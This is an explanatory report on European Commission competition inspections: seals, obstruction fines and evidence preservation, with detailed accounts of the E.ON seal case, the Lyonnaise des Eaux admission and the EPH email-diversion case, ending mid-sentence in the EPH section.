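# Seals, obstruction fines and data preservation in EU competition inspections, and their use for AI data centres

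## How a Commission inspection works and what counts as obstruction

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, enforces EU competition law. That law prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position and from forming cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. To find evidence of either, the Commission can send officials to a company's offices without warning. Such a visit is officially called an inspection, but lawyers and journalists mostly call it a "dawn raid". The officials may read and copy records, seal rooms overnight and question staff. If the company obstructs them, the Commission can fine it, even if no one ever proves the suspected violation.

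These powers come from the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), or Regulation 1/2003, which came into force on 1 May 2004. The Commission has since fined companies over broken seals, an unblocked email account and deleted chat messages. Those cases are relevant outside competition law too, because an inspector sent to a data centre to check which AI models a company is training would face much the same difficulty as one looking for a cartel. In both cases, the company's own staff control the digital evidence and can delete it in seconds.

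### Why nobody calls ahead

Customers see a cartel's price but not the agreement behind it. The proof of that agreement is in the members' own emails, chats and notebooks, which are often held by the people they incriminate. McCann FitzGerald's *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids* says the Commission prefers to arrive swiftly, early in the morning, so that officials can secure the records before anyone tampers with them. The Council of the EU wrote in the preamble to the Regulation that the Commission needed stronger powers because infringements were becoming harder to detect.

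As a less intrusive option, the Commission can demand information in writing under Article 18, set a deadline, and fine a company whose reply is incomplete. But the request shows the company what the Commission is looking for, and the company has until the deadline to decide what to disclose. According to a commentary on LexBlog, the General Court, the EU court that first hears companies' challenges, confirmed in 2025 that the Commission has some discretion in choosing between a written request and an inspection.

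### What authorises an inspection

Inspectors can arrive with either a written authorisation or a formal decision under Article 20(4). A company that receives only an authorisation may refuse the inspection, but if it lets the inspectors in, it must produce complete records. If there is a decision, the company must submit to the inspection. Before adopting a decision, the Commission must consult the competition authority of the country concerned. The decision must state the inspection's subject matter, purpose and start date, the possible penalties, and the company's right to challenge the decision in court.

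The stated subject of an inspection limits the search, so companies dispute how precise it has to be. According to *Dawn Raids by the European Commission*, by the law firm Steptoe, the Commission must disclose the facts it presumes in enough detail for the company to understand what the inspection is about and therefore what it has to cooperate with. The Commission need not define the market or state the period of the suspected infringement.

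The Commission also needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before an inspection. Lawyers call these "sufficient indicia", meaning evidence that falls short of proof but makes the suspicion more than a hunch. The evidence may come from a cartel member that confessed in return for leniency, or from the Commission's own staff, as it did in the case of the tyre maker Michelin. They suspected that Michelin had used public statements to let competitors know its future prices, and they inspected its French premises in January 2024. Michelin complained that the inspection decision was arbitrary and poorly reasoned, and in July 2025 the General Court annulled part of it, as Hengeler Mueller's *Dawn Raids and Paper Trails* recounts. So the courts do check the grounds, but in that case the ruling came about eighteen months after the inspection.

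No judge reviews an ordinary Commission inspection beforehand. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening in Competition Dawn Raids Across Europe* (2026) contrasts this with the United Kingdom and most EU countries, where a judge reviews the most intrusive raids before they start, and argues that the EU's position cannot last indefinitely. A few weeks later, however, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the Portuguese competition authority's seizure of business emails without an investigating judge's permission. According to the Court's press release on the 16 July judgment, *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), EU law does not in principle require a court's permission in advance, provided that the law strictly limits the seizures and a court can review them fully afterwards. But if searching a phone or computer used both privately and for work would seriously intrude on someone's private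 life, a court or an independent body has to approve access first. Since the case was about a national authority, it does not directly settle what the Commission's own inspectors may do with an employee's phone.

### The five powers

The Council of the EU listed the inspectors' powers in Article 20(2), under the letters (a) to (e).

The first power is to enter any premises, land or means of transport of the company, including company cars. All the other powers depend on this one, because the Commission cannot search a company's systems from Brussels without first entering its premises. This looks dated now that so much data is stored elsewhere, and Mayer Brown expects a draft law revising the Regulation in the first half of 2027.

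Once inside, inspectors may examine the company's business records, "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), its public guide for inspected companies, applies this rule to cloud services, servers, laptops, phones and backup tapes. The rule also covers an employee's private device if the employee uses it for work and the inspectors find it on the premises.

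The third power is to take copies or extracts, but not originals. The Commission explained the practical effect in a text, carried by EUbusiness, on its €38 million fine against the German energy company E.ON for a broken seal. It said that officials have to search on site because they cannot take filing cabinets and computers back to headquarters to read, and that the search usually lasts more than a day.

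Inspectors therefore have a fourth power, to seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. A seal protects what they have found but not yet copied while they are away overnight. According to the preamble, seals should normally stay on for no more than 72 hours.

Last, inspectors may ask any representative or member of staff to explain facts or documents that relate to the subject of the inspection, and may record the answers. The questioning is narrower than a police interrogation. According to the preamble, the Commission cannot force a company that is complying with a decision to admit an infringement, but the company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even damaging ones.

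### Locked doors and private homes

The Commission has no police force, so if a company refuses to let inspectors in, Article 20(6) obliges the country where the premises are to help, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission before the police can act, and the Commission may apply for it in advance. The national judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is authentic and that the use of force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do so, the judge may ask the Commission why it suspects an infringement and how serious the suspected infringement is. The judge may not ask for the Commission's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU courts can rule on whether the decision is lawful.

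Under Article 21, the Commission can also inspect the home of a director, manager or other employee if it reasonably suspects that business records kept there could help prove a serious violation. It always needs permission from a national court first. Inspectors have fewer powers in a home than at business premises. They may enter it and examine and copy records, but they may not seal a room or demand explanations. The provisions on obstruction fines refer to inspections under Article 20, not Article 21, so as worded they do not cover a manager who hides a laptop from inspectors at home.

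### Three days inside a company

The European Commission's explanatory note, revised in March 2024 and still on its *Inspections* page, describes the steps of an inspection but doesn't give times of day. With plausible times added, a three-day inspection of a mid-sized office would go roughly like this.

The inspectors arrive at reception at nine on Tuesday morning. They show their identification and written authorisations, and hand over a certified copy of the decision. Someone at the company signs a minute of notification, which certifies delivery but does not give consent. The inspectors will explain the procedure, but the company cannot make them justify the decision or add to it. From this point the company must take all appropriate measures to preserve evidence, and it is responsible for telling its staff about this duty.

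The inspectors may enter and choose the offices they want to work in without waiting for the company's outside lawyers. They will accept only a short delay for the lawyers to arrive before they start reading, copying and sealing.

The inspectors meet the IT staff, who must explain how the company's systems fit together and provide administrator access. The inspectors might also ask them to block a sales director's account temporarily, disconnect a running computer from the network, or switch on a litigation hold, a built-in function that preserves data even if a user tries to delete it. The inspectors rely on company staff, whom they do not control, to carry out these measures, and an administrator could later unblock the account. The company must not interfere with the measures once they are in place, and the inspectors can ask for log files that show how the staff carried them out.

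From about eleven, the inspectors collect laptops, phones and storage drives and make forensic copies, which are exact duplicates they can search without altering the originals. These copies can include deleted files that the inspectors recover. They may return a device once they have a readable copy, or keep it under their control until they leave. Meanwhile, other inspectors go through paper files and question staff. If an employee with no authority to speak for the company answers a question, the Commission gives the company a deadline to correct or add to the answer.

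Inspectors must keep to normal office hours unless the company allows them to stay later. When they leave for the night, they lock the material they have not finished examining in one room and fix a seal across the door. The seal is a strip of tough plastic film that permanently shows the word VOID if anyone peels it off. The inspectors record the sealing in a minute. The company is responsible for the seal overnight, so in practice the cleaners and the night guard need to know about it.

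On Wednesday morning the inspectors examine the seal, record its condition in a second minute and remove it. They spend most of the day searching. The company's representatives may watch as long as they do not interfere. When an inspector selects one attachment to an email, the inspectors usually take the whole message, including any other attachments. They put the seals back on in the evening.

On Thursday, the company reviews what the inspectors want to take. It can object that an item falls outside the subject of the inspection, contains sensitive personal data such as health records, or is covered by legal privilege, which protects certain communications with independent lawyers. Mayer Brown notes that advice from a company's in-house lawyers does not qualify. The inspectors then ask the company to sign a list of the exported items. The company receives a full set on a USB stick or similar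 device, and the inspectors take two identical encrypted sets. A demonstration stick on the Commission's website also contains a hash value, a short code computed from the data. If someone later alters a file, the same computation gives a different code.

Before leaving, the inspectors wipe their own storage equipment so thoroughly that no known technique could recover the data. If they have run out of time, they can put a copy of the unsearched data in a sealed envelope and continue the search in Brussels. The company must continue to preserve evidence after the inspectors leave.

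Real inspections can run longer. In its investigation of the fragrance industry, the Commission adopted one inspection decision on 10 February 2023, and its officials were on the premises from 7 to 10 March, according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2024). The decision had to stay secret for the 25 days before the inspection began.

### What the Commission can fine

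"Obstruction" is a convenient label, but the word does not appear in the list of fines in Article 23(1). To fine a company, the Commission has to fit what happened under one of the listed headings. Letters (a) and (b) deal with requests for information. The provisions that matter for inspections are these:

| Provision | Conduct | Highest amount |
|---|---|---|
| Article 23(1)(c) | Producing required records in incomplete form during an Article 20 inspection, or refusing to submit to an inspection ordered by decision | 1% of total turnover in the preceding business year |
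| Article 23(1)(d) | Giving an incorrect or misleading answer, failing to correct a staff member's wrong answer in time, or failing to answer fully in an inspection ordered by decision | 1%, as above |
| Article 23(1)(e) | Broken seals | 1%, as above |
| Article 24(1)(e) | Continuing to refuse an inspection ordered by decision | 5% of average daily turnover for each day |
| Article 23(2)(a) | The cartel or abuse of dominance itself | 10% of total turnover in the preceding business year |

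The list does not mention deleting files, but when an employee of the fragrance maker IFF deleted WhatsApp messages during the 2023 inspection, the Commission treated this as producing records in incomplete form, under letter (c). It could do so because it reads the duty to submit to inspections broadly. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) describes a duty of active cooperation, under which a company must make available all information relating to the subject of the investigation.

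Negligence is enough for a fine under every heading of Article 23(1). The European Commission warns companies that deleting business records may be obstruction even if nobody meant any harm, and automatic deletion of old messages that no one thought to switch off could plausibly qualify. The wording on seals is broader, because letter (e) requires only that seals "have been broken", without specifying by whom, while letters (a) to (d) all describe something the companies do or fail to do.

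The percentages are ceilings, and below them the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A group with yearly sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €100 million for obstruction, compared with €1 billion for the cartel. The daily penalty for refusing entry could reach about €1.4 million, which would add up to €100 million after 73 days. This penalty is meant to make the company comply, and once it does, the Commission may settle for a lower sum. Daily penalties can get a locked door opened, but they can't bring back a message that is already gone, so only the one-off fine is left for that.

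The Commission can fine a company separately for obstruction and for the competition offence. Before the E.ON case, it dealt with obstruction by raising the fine for the competition offence, so it first had to prove that offence. Now it can punish the obstruction alone. It normally has three years to fine obstruction and five to fine the competition offence, but each formal step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a total of twice its original length. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

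The Commission fines the undertaking, the economic unit that competition law treats as one business, which is often an entire corporate group. The Regulation classes these fines as non-criminal and provides for none against the individual who deleted the data. At IFF, that individual worked for the French subsidiary, and the European Commission (2024) opened its case against both the subsidiary and its parent company, International Flavors & Fragrances Inc.

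## The broken seals at E.ON and Lyonnaise des Eaux

On 30 January 2008 the Commission imposed its first fine for a broken seal, €38 million on E.ON Energie, the Munich subsidiary of the German energy group E.ON. E.ON Energie challenged the fine before the General Court (case T-141/08) and lost in December 2010, then appealed to the Court of Justice (case C-89/11 P) and lost again in November 2012. In 2011 the Commission also fined the French water company Lyonnaise des Eaux and its parent, Suez Environnement, €8 million. They had admitted the breach, so most EU case law on proving a broken seal comes from the E.ON Energie case.

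### One night in Munich

On 24 May 2006 the Commission ordered an inspection of the E.ON group, which it suspected of taking part in anti-competitive agreements on the German energy markets. According to *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on the final appeal, four Commission officials and six from the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, went to E.ON Energie's offices on the afternoon of 29 May. The company said it had no objection.

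The inspection began at three in the afternoon, according to *Breaching the seal* by the law firm Fieldfisher. By evening the inspectors had picked out more documents than they could copy or even list, so they put the documents in room G.505, which the company had made available. The team leader locked the door and stuck a seal across the gap between door and frame, with about two-thirds of it on the door. Representatives of the Commission, the Bundeskartellamt and E.ON signed a record of the sealing. Fieldfisher adds that the E.ON representative who signed knew what the seal meant and what would follow if anyone broke it. The inspectors took the key with them when they left.

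According to Courthouse News, they did not know that 20 master keys also opened the door. E.ON at first said that the Commission had the only key, according to the Commission's text on EUbusiness. The company disclosed the other 20 later, when it answered a written request for information.

The seal was a blue plastic label, 9 centimetres by 6, with the stars of the European flag and a warning that the Commission could impose a fine if anyone broke it. 3M had made the material in December 2002. White adhesive holds the label to the door. When someone peels the label off, some of the adhesive stays on the door and spells the word VOID, repeated over the whole area of the label in letters about 5 millimetres high. The label turns transparent where it has lost adhesive, so the same words appear on it too. It is very hard to put the label back exactly where it was, and a small error leaves adhesive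 showing along the edges.

### Two millimetres

The inspectors returned at about a quarter to nine the next morning. The seal was still stuck to the door, untorn, but their report describes the whole label as displaced by about 2 millimetres, upwards and sideways, with adhesive visible along the lower and right-hand edges. The word VOID was clearly legible across the entire surface.

Half an hour later the team leader opened the door. The label came off the door but stayed attached to the frame, so the inspectors could see its back. It had white traces of adhesive beside the transparent letters instead of on them. One would expect this if someone had lifted the film, leaving white letters on the door, and then pressed it back slightly out of line, so that it picked up adhesive in the wrong places.

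Nobody photographed the seal before the door was opened, so the main evidence of how it had looked at 8:45 a.m. was an inspector's account. The only pictures were taken on a mobile phone that afternoon. E.ON refused to sign the report. The next day it submitted a statement saying that the documents in the room showed no change, that the VOID lettering left on the door frame was completely intact, and that the sealing had seemed unusually long to one person who was there.

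### The innocent explanations

The Commission took another 20 months to reach a decision. It sent questions to E.ON, 3M, the cleaning company and the building's security service, and all ten inspectors filled in questionnaires about what they had seen. E.ON commissioned three reports from a scientific institute. The Commission hired a sworn expert in adhesives, identified in the judgment only as Mr Kr., who wrote two reports.

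According to EUbusiness, E.ON first suggested that a cleaner had moved the seal while wiping the door. Later it proposed vibration, humidity, a chemical effect of the cleaning product, the age of the seal, a dirty door and careless application of the seal. The General Court examined all of these explanations, and the Court of Justice summarised its findings point by point.

E.ON argued that vibration from people using G.506, the room next door, could have loosened the seal. The institute had tested how the film reacts to shearing, peeling and compression. The Commission accepted that a rattling door might loosen a millimetre or two of film along the gap between door and frame, but said this could not produce VOID across the whole label or put glue on the back. The General Court found that E.ON had not proved that vibration altered the seal, alone or together with humidity.

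The cleaning product, Synto, got more attention. The Commission obtained the same detergent from the cleaning company and tested it. The institute also tested film treated with Synto, and in its third report it combined the detergent with ageing and damp air. The General Court criticised the institute's small samples and the amount of detergent it used, and noted that E.ON had refused to use original seals or to let a Commission official watch. These are good reasons to discount a test that one side has paid for. Better tests might not have saved E.ON, because the General Court added that the company should have told the cleaning firm about the seal and made sure that its employee did not break it.

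E.ON also pointed to the humidity in Munich that night, but it could not show that damp air had made the lettering appear.

E.ON's best argument was probably that the seal was past its shelf life. The Commission answered that its seals had no expiry date and that only the product guarantee might have run out. On the same visit, the inspectors had put other seals from the same batch on three filing cabinets, and none of those showed VOID. The Commission later tested many more from the batch, and they worked too. E.ON replied, correctly, that mass production can turn out a single faulty item among many good ones. It added that a filing cabinet differs from a soundproofed door in an anodised aluminium frame. But 3M had said, and Mr Kr.'s tests confirmed, that this type of seal suits practically any surface, and E.ON did not contest that finding on appeal.

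The complaints about a dirty door and an unsuitable surface did not explain how an untouched seal could look broken. Dirt makes a seal stick badly, so it may fail to show VOID even after someone peels it off, which would help a company that had broken it. 3M, the manufacturer, recommended extra security measures where tampering could have severe consequences, and the General Court likewise read this advice as a precaution against missed breaches rather than false alarms.

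The courts never fully answered one of E.ON's points. The company argued that if lifting and re-sticking a seal damages the lettering underneath, the intact letters on the frame proved that nobody had re-stuck that part of the label. Yet VOID had appeared there too, so the lettering could appear without anyone lifting the film, and the same could have happened on the door. The General Court dismissed this as irrelevant and declined to rule on whether such seals can give false alarms at all. The Court of Justice treated the matter as a question of fact, which it does not reopen on appeal. Neither court established how often an untouched seal shows VOID. The other two signs therefore matter a good deal, because a chemical false alarm might explain the letters but would not obviously move the whole label by 2 millimetres and leave glue in the wrong places on its back.

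The Commission did not help its case when, in October 2007, it asked its expert, Mr Kr., to "confirm" that the factors E.ON had listed "cannot have led" to a false alarm. E.ON objected, with some justification, that the questions were leading. The General Court accepted them, partly because Mr Kr. had reworded them in an open form before answering.

### What the Commission did not have to prove

About two weeks before the decision, E.ON sent the Commission sworn statements from 20 people who, it said, had held keys to G.505 that evening. Each declared that between 7 p.m. and 9:30 a.m. the next day they had either been outside building G or had not opened the door. The General Court found the statements irrelevant because the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room.

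The Commission also did not have to prove that a document was missing. The inspectors could not have done so, since they had no complete list of what they had left behind the seal. The Court of Justice explained that the rule protects inspections from the doubt that a broken seal casts on the evidence behind it, and that doubt is the same whether or not anyone opened the door. The Commission had argued more practically, in its text on EUbusiness, that if it had to prove what happened overnight, it would need to post someone at the door, which would make the seal unnecessary.

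The Commission also did not have to identify who broke the seal. It held E.ON responsible because E.ON controlled the building. The General Court added that, on the undisputed facts, only people authorised by E.ON were inside at the time. It rejected the argument that only the keyholders counted as the company's staff or representatives.

The Commission then only had to establish that someone had broken the seal after the inspectors fixed it properly, and that this had happened at least through negligence. To show that the seal had been broken, it had the signed record of the sealing, the report from the next morning and the inspectors' statements. Eight inspectors who were present confirmed that the seal had changed, a conclusion they reached after comparing it with the seals elsewhere in the building. E.ON took the comparison as a sign of doubt, but the General Court thought it a reasonable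 check because none of them had dealt with a broken seal before.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

E.ON's main legal complaint was that the General Court had made it prove its innocence. The presumption of innocence applies to competition fines, and judges who are still in doubt must find for the company. E.ON had offered several ways in which a seal might change without anyone touching it, but these were not enough.

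The Court of Justice answered by drawing on two lines of earlier cartel cases. In the first, the Commission had no direct evidence of an agreement but inferred one from facts such as rivals behaving in the same way, because it saw no other explanation. A company can defeat such a case by offering another plausible explanation. In the second, the Commission had shown that a company attended meetings with a plainly anti-competitive purpose. The company then has to show that it had an innocent reason for attending.

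The judges treated the broken seal like evidence of meetings. E.ON objected that the word VOID on a piece of plastic is ambiguous, unlike the minutes of a meeting. But once the Commission has evidence that is sufficient in principle, as it did here, the company must prove both that the circumstance it relies on existed and that this circumstance undermines the evidence. E.ON therefore had to show that the seal was old and that age makes VOID appear.

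The burden does not pass to the company if the Commission's own conduct has made such proof impossible. E.ON relied on this exception too, pointing to the out-of-date seal and the missing photographs. The General Court found that the Commission had not created any real uncertainty, and the Court of Justice would not revisit that assessment.

The Court's practical reason was that the Commission could not use seals if the mere possibility of a defect were a defence. This is persuasive up to a point, because any company could say that its seal might have been faulty. But the Commission's need for seals has no bearing on how reliable a particular piece of film is. The rule also works better when applied to a company like E.ON, which could pay for three laboratory reports, than it would for a small firm.

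### Negligence

The Commission found that E.ON had acted "at least negligently", and the General Court agreed. The Commission never claimed that E.ON had broken the seal on purpose. The court said that E.ON had to "take all necessary measures to prevent any tampering with the seal", as quoted by Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

E.ON had a security service at its disposal but had not told everyone in the building to leave the seal alone. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2011), a law firm's note to clients shortly after the first judgment, concluded that a company should warn everyone who has access.

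It is less clear what precautions would have been enough. A company that had briefed its cleaners and put a guard in the corridor would have a better case, but if the seal was still broken, the Commission could reply that the company must have failed to take some necessary measure. On this reading, the duty to take "all necessary measures" comes close to making a company liable for any seal broken by people it has let into the building.

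### How €38 million came to be the figure

The Commission has published guidelines on how it calculates cartel fines, but it had none for broken seals. The General Court concluded that the Commission therefore did not have to state a starting amount or put a number on each factor that raised or lowered the fine. The Commission's decision gives reasons for the €38 million fine but no calculation of the amount.

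In setting the fine, the Commission first considered the seriousness of the breach. The documents behind the door had not been catalogued, and the Commission already had indications that E.ON had broken the competition rules. The fine also had to be high enough that no company would find it worthwhile to break a seal. E.ON was one of Europe's largest energy companies and had plenty of legal expertise. The Commission said it had not set a higher fine because nobody had been fined under the provision before. The General Court gave little weight to the rule's novelty, because the Council had adopted it more than three years earlier and inspectors had already sealed rooms at other companies in the group.

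E.ON argued for a lower fine on several grounds, but the General Court did not reduce it. The court held that negligence was not a mitigating factor, because the Regulation covers both negligent and intentional breaches. It also held that it was irrelevant that nobody could show that documents had gone missing. E.ON received no credit for the expert reports or for questioning the keyholders, because it had undertaken both in its own defence and they had not made the Commission's work easier.

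By the Commission's figures, the €38 million fine was about 0.14% of E.ON Energie's yearly turnover, roughly a seventh of the 1% it could have imposed. The Court of Justice also compared the fine with the 10% cap for the competition offence itself. A company that removes evidence may escape that larger fine, and once a seal is broken, no one can rule out that evidence was removed. The Court said that, in light of this, 0.14% was not excessive as a deterrent.

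The Court of Justice was also applying a lenient test. On appeal, it intervenes only if a fine is so excessive as to be disproportionate, and does not decide what the right amount would have been.

### The Advocate General's objection

Before the Court of Justice decides a case, one of its Advocates General may give an independent opinion, which the judges are free to reject. Bot (2012), in *Opinion of Advocate General Bot delivered on 21 June 2012*, sided with the Commission on the burden of proof and the state of the seal. He noted in passing that the General Court's rule on proof went further than the earlier judgments it had cited, but he saw no error in it. He thought E.ON should win on the fine.

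Bot began with the fact that the Commission investigates a company, brings the case against it and then decides the penalty. European human rights law allows this only if a court can afterwards re-examine everything, including the amount. The General Court has that power, but in Bot's view it had not fully used it. On four of the six points in its assessment, it had expressly referred to the Commission's own view. It had then declared that €38 million was not disproportionate without working out for itself what a just penalty would be.

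Bot's best example was the turnover figures. If the €38 million fine was 0.14% of turnover, then turnover was about €27.1 billion. But Bot found a figure of €23.2 billion in E.ON Energie's annual report for 2005, and the company said €25 billion at the hearing. No one had resolved the discrepancy, although both the Commission and the General Court had justified the fine by the company's size.

He also disagreed about negligence. He wrote that a careless breach is an infringement under the Regulation, just as a deliberate one is, but that this does not determine the size of the fine. The Commission's guidelines on cartel fines treat negligence as a mitigating circumstance, and he saw no reason to treat it differently here. He proposed sending the case back to the General Court to reassess the fine.

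Five days later the Commission asked the Court to reopen the hearing, arguing that some of the questions he had raised were new. The Court of Justice refused, saying it had enough information to decide, and then ruled in the Commission's favour. E.ON had not contested the figure of 0.14% in either court, so the judges took it as established. They considered the General Court's three reasons (the gravity of the breach, the company's size and the need to deter) sufficient to support the amount. They did not address his point about negligence.

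The discrepancy in turnover would hardly have changed the outcome, because on the lower figures the fine is 0.15% or 0.16% of turnover, still far below the cap. Bot's criticism of the review itself is harder to dismiss. When the Commission publishes no method for setting a fine, and the one court with full power to reset the amount mostly endorses the Commission's reasons, a company has no real way to find out why it is paying €38 million rather than €20 million or €60 million.

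### An admission in Paris

The Commission's next seal case was much simpler. From 13 to 16 April 2010 it inspected several French water companies, including Veolia, Saur and Lyonnaise des Eaux, a wholly owned subsidiary of Suez Environnement. According to McGuireWoods' *EU/UK Competition Law Newsletter* (2011), the inspectors sealed a room at Lyonnaise des Eaux at the end of the first day and found the seal broken the next morning. EUbusiness reported that the seal had been on an office door, and Courthouse News places it at the company's Paris headquarters.

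The Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 June. Suez publicly called the breach "unfortunate" (Agence Europe, 2010). Suez and its subsidiary then admitted that an employee of Lyonnaise des Eaux had broken the seal, but maintained that it was not deliberate. EUbusiness' *EU fines Suez Environnement over antitrust probe* (2011) quotes the company as calling it "inadvertent". This was no defence, because negligence is enough for a fine. The Commission imposed the €8 million fine on 24 May 2011, 13 months after the breach. Its press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (European Commission, 2011), called the breach a serious infringement because it undermines the effectiveness of inspections.

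The Commission considered the breach as serious as E.ON's, but the fine was about a fifth of the size. According to Courthouse News, the Commission said it had taken the companies' cooperation into account. The same report gives the group's revenue as almost $20 billion and the fine as $11.5 million, or roughly 0.06% of revenue. Suez therefore paid less than half as much as E.ON as a share of revenue, even though it could no longer argue, as E.ON could, that the provision was untested.

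Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference between the fines was due to the admission, because the cases also differed in other ways. The admission did make the Commission's work easier, since there was no need for rival laboratories or an argument about detergent. But the Commission had no published method for setting these fines in 2008, so there is no standard rate from which to measure the discount.

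Suez denied the competition offence that the inspectors had come to investigate. The Commission opened formal proceedings on that offence only in January 2012, eight months after the seal fine, according to MLex's *EC opens antitrust proceedings against companies in French water sector* (2012). The proceedings covered Saur, Veolia, Suez with Lyonnaise des Eaux, and the industry's trade association. The Commission was investigating whether the companies had coordinated their behaviour, particularly on elements of the price of water.

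### What a seal can and cannot prove

A broken seal is evidence only that someone lifted the film between two inspections of it, and even that depends on written records. In Munich, the label on the door would have proved little without the record signed the evening before, which established that the seal was intact and properly stuck down when the inspectors left. Photographs taken then and the next morning, before anyone touched the door, would have left E.ON much less to dispute.

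The seals did not show who had broken them or at what hour of the night. In Paris, the Commission knew that an employee was responsible because the companies said so. In Munich, E.ON admitted nothing, and the public record contains no name and no finding that anyone entered the room. The law deals with this by holding the company responsible for a broken seal, whoever broke it. But if someone did take a document out of G.505, the inspectors never learned what it was.

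An intact seal also has limits. It covers one door but not the other ways into a room, and it may come off a greasy or unsuitable surface without leaving a mark. It also does not physically stop anyone from entering. With 20 spare keys in circulation, only the fear of being found out in the morning kept people out of the room.

The inspectors had sealed the room because they had run out of time to go through the documents in it. They therefore had no full list that they could use the next day to check whether anything was missing.

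## The unblocked email account and diverted emails at EPH in Prague

Inspectors can't put a physical seal on an email account, as they could on the room holding E.ON's documents in Munich. When the Commission inspected the Czech energy company Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH) and its subsidiary EP Investment Advisors (EPIA) in Prague in November 2009, the inspectors asked the IT staff to change the passwords of four email accounts. Within a few hours, the owner of one account had regained access. The next day, an executive arranged for his incoming emails to be held back on a server.

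The Commission fined EPH and EPIA €2.5 million in March 2012. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Crackdown on IT Obstruction of Dawn Raids*, this was the Commission's first fine specifically for obstructing a search of computer data. The companies challenged the fine, and the General Court (2014) dismissed their case (T-272/12) on 26 November 2014.

### An inspection announced in the press

The Commission mainly suspected ČEZ, the dominant Czech electricity company. CEZ Group (2009) said the Commission had been told that ČEZ might be obstructing rivals' power plant projects, limiting the trade in brown coal and influencing wholesale electricity prices. According to Mondaq, the Commission thought ČEZ might have acted alone or with others. It inspected EPH in the same round.

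EPH had warning of the visit. *Dawn Raid Leaked?* (2009), on the competition law blog Chillin'Competition, noted that the Czech news site Euro.cz had reported the raid on ČEZ 19 hours in advance. EPH's spokesman, whom the judgment calls Mr M., had told Euro.cz that proceedings against the company would be very surprising but that it would not oppose them. At 5:47 p.m. on 23 November he emailed a link to the article to several colleagues, including EPH's chairman, its legal counsel and Mr J., the executive director of EPIA. The next morning, the inspectors asked for the email accounts of those three men and Mr M.

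### Tuesday: four new passwords

At 9:30 a.m. on 24 November, seven Commission officials and four from the Czech competition authority arrived at the companies' offices on the fifth floor of a Prague building. They gave the inspection decision and the Commission's explanatory note to Mr J., who also sat on EPH's board. The companies said they had no objection. An inspector then told Mr J. that the IT department had to block the four accounts and give each a new password that only the inspectors knew.

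An administrator can block an account in this way simply by changing the password, which locks the owner out and lets the inspectors log in and read the emails. The emails stay where they are, but the server continues to receive new ones for the account, and the administrator can change the password again at any time.

EPH and EPIA had no IT department of their own. Their former parent, J&T Finance Group, had sold them in October, and one of its subsidiaries, J&T Banka, was still running their IT until they moved to new offices. J&T Banka's IT department had eight employees, who worked in a single room on the third floor. All emails to EPH and EPIA passed through a J&T Finance Group server before reaching individual mailboxes.

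At about 11:30 the inspector responsible for IT asked Mr H., the head of the department, to block the accounts until the inspectors said otherwise. An hour later one of Mr H.'s staff changed the passwords while both men were present.

At about 2 p.m. Mr M., who was working from home, phoned the IT department because he could not get into his email. A different technician answered and reset his password. A log file later showed that someone had been connected to the account continuously for a little over 22 hours, from 2:50 that afternoon until 1:05 p.m. the next day.

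### Wednesday and Thursday: the inbox without new emails

The inspectors found out on Wednesday, when their IT specialist tried to open Mr M.'s account and the password no longer worked. The specialist asked the department to block the account again.

Around noon the same day, Mr J. asked Mr H. to stop new emails from reaching the four blocked mailboxes. Mr H. passed the instruction on to his staff, who applied it only to Mr J.'s account. Emails sent to Mr J. then stayed on the J&T Finance Group server, and nobody told the inspectors. The companies' outside competition lawyers arrived that afternoon.

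At noon on Thursday, the last day of the inspection, the inspectors were going through Mr J.'s mailbox and noticed that it contained no new emails. Mr H. then explained what he had done. The missing emails were the inspectors' only sign that something was wrong, and they might not have noticed it in the mailbox of someone who gets little email.

Mr H. signed minutes that set out the original instruction, the password reset and the diversion. The companies had until 1 December to correct the minutes. They later questioned the minutes' evidential value before the Commission, but did not dispute their content in court. They never challenged the log file either. So EPH and EPIA, unlike E.ON, did not dispute what had physically happened.

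### Why the reset was negligent

The list of fines has no separate heading for email accounts, so the Commission treated both incidents as a refusal to submit to the inspection under Article 23(1)(c). The General Court accepted this for the unblocked account because the inspectors had asked for exclusive access and had not got it, although a technician helping a colleague who could not log in would not usually be called a refusal.

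The Commission considered the reset negligent and blamed Mr H. rather than the technician or Mr M. An inspector had briefed Mr H. separately and in detail, so he should have told his staff promptly about the block and made sure they followed the instructions. The companies said Mr M. did not know about the block, or even that an inspection was under way. The court considered this irrelevant because the negligence lay in Mr H.'s failure to pass on the instruction.

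They also claimed that Mr H. had not had time to tell his staff. The court found no evidence for this, and the companies had not mentioned it in a letter to the Commission a few days after the inspection. The excuse was also weak because Mr H. had about an hour and a half between the password change and the phone call, and his whole department sat in one room.

### Why the diversion was intentional

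The inspectors had told both Mr J. and Mr H. directly that they needed exclusive access to the four accounts, and had made no exception for new emails. The Commission concluded that both men must have known they were not allowed to change the accounts' settings, and the court agreed.

The companies claimed Mr J. had told the inspectors about his plan, but offered nothing to support this. They also said he had understood he was not to tell anyone about the inspection. The court replied that he had personally received the decision and the explanatory note, and so could not blame poor communication for what he did on his own initiative.

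To find intent, the court needed only to establish that Mr J. and Mr H. had knowingly acted against the instruction. It did not establish why Mr J. wanted the emails held back, or that any of them contained something damaging. It did observe that the companies had offered no plausible alternative explanation.

### The copies on the server

The companies' main defence was that the inspectors had lost nothing. They argued that electronic files are hard to destroy and that the system automatically copied them to the server. They said Mr J.'s diverted emails were on that server too, where the inspectors could have looked at them, and that Mr M. could not have altered anything on his office computer's hard drive because he had logged in from home. They also said the Commission should at least have checked when the last backup was made, and pointed out that it had recovered deleted files in an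 earlier case.

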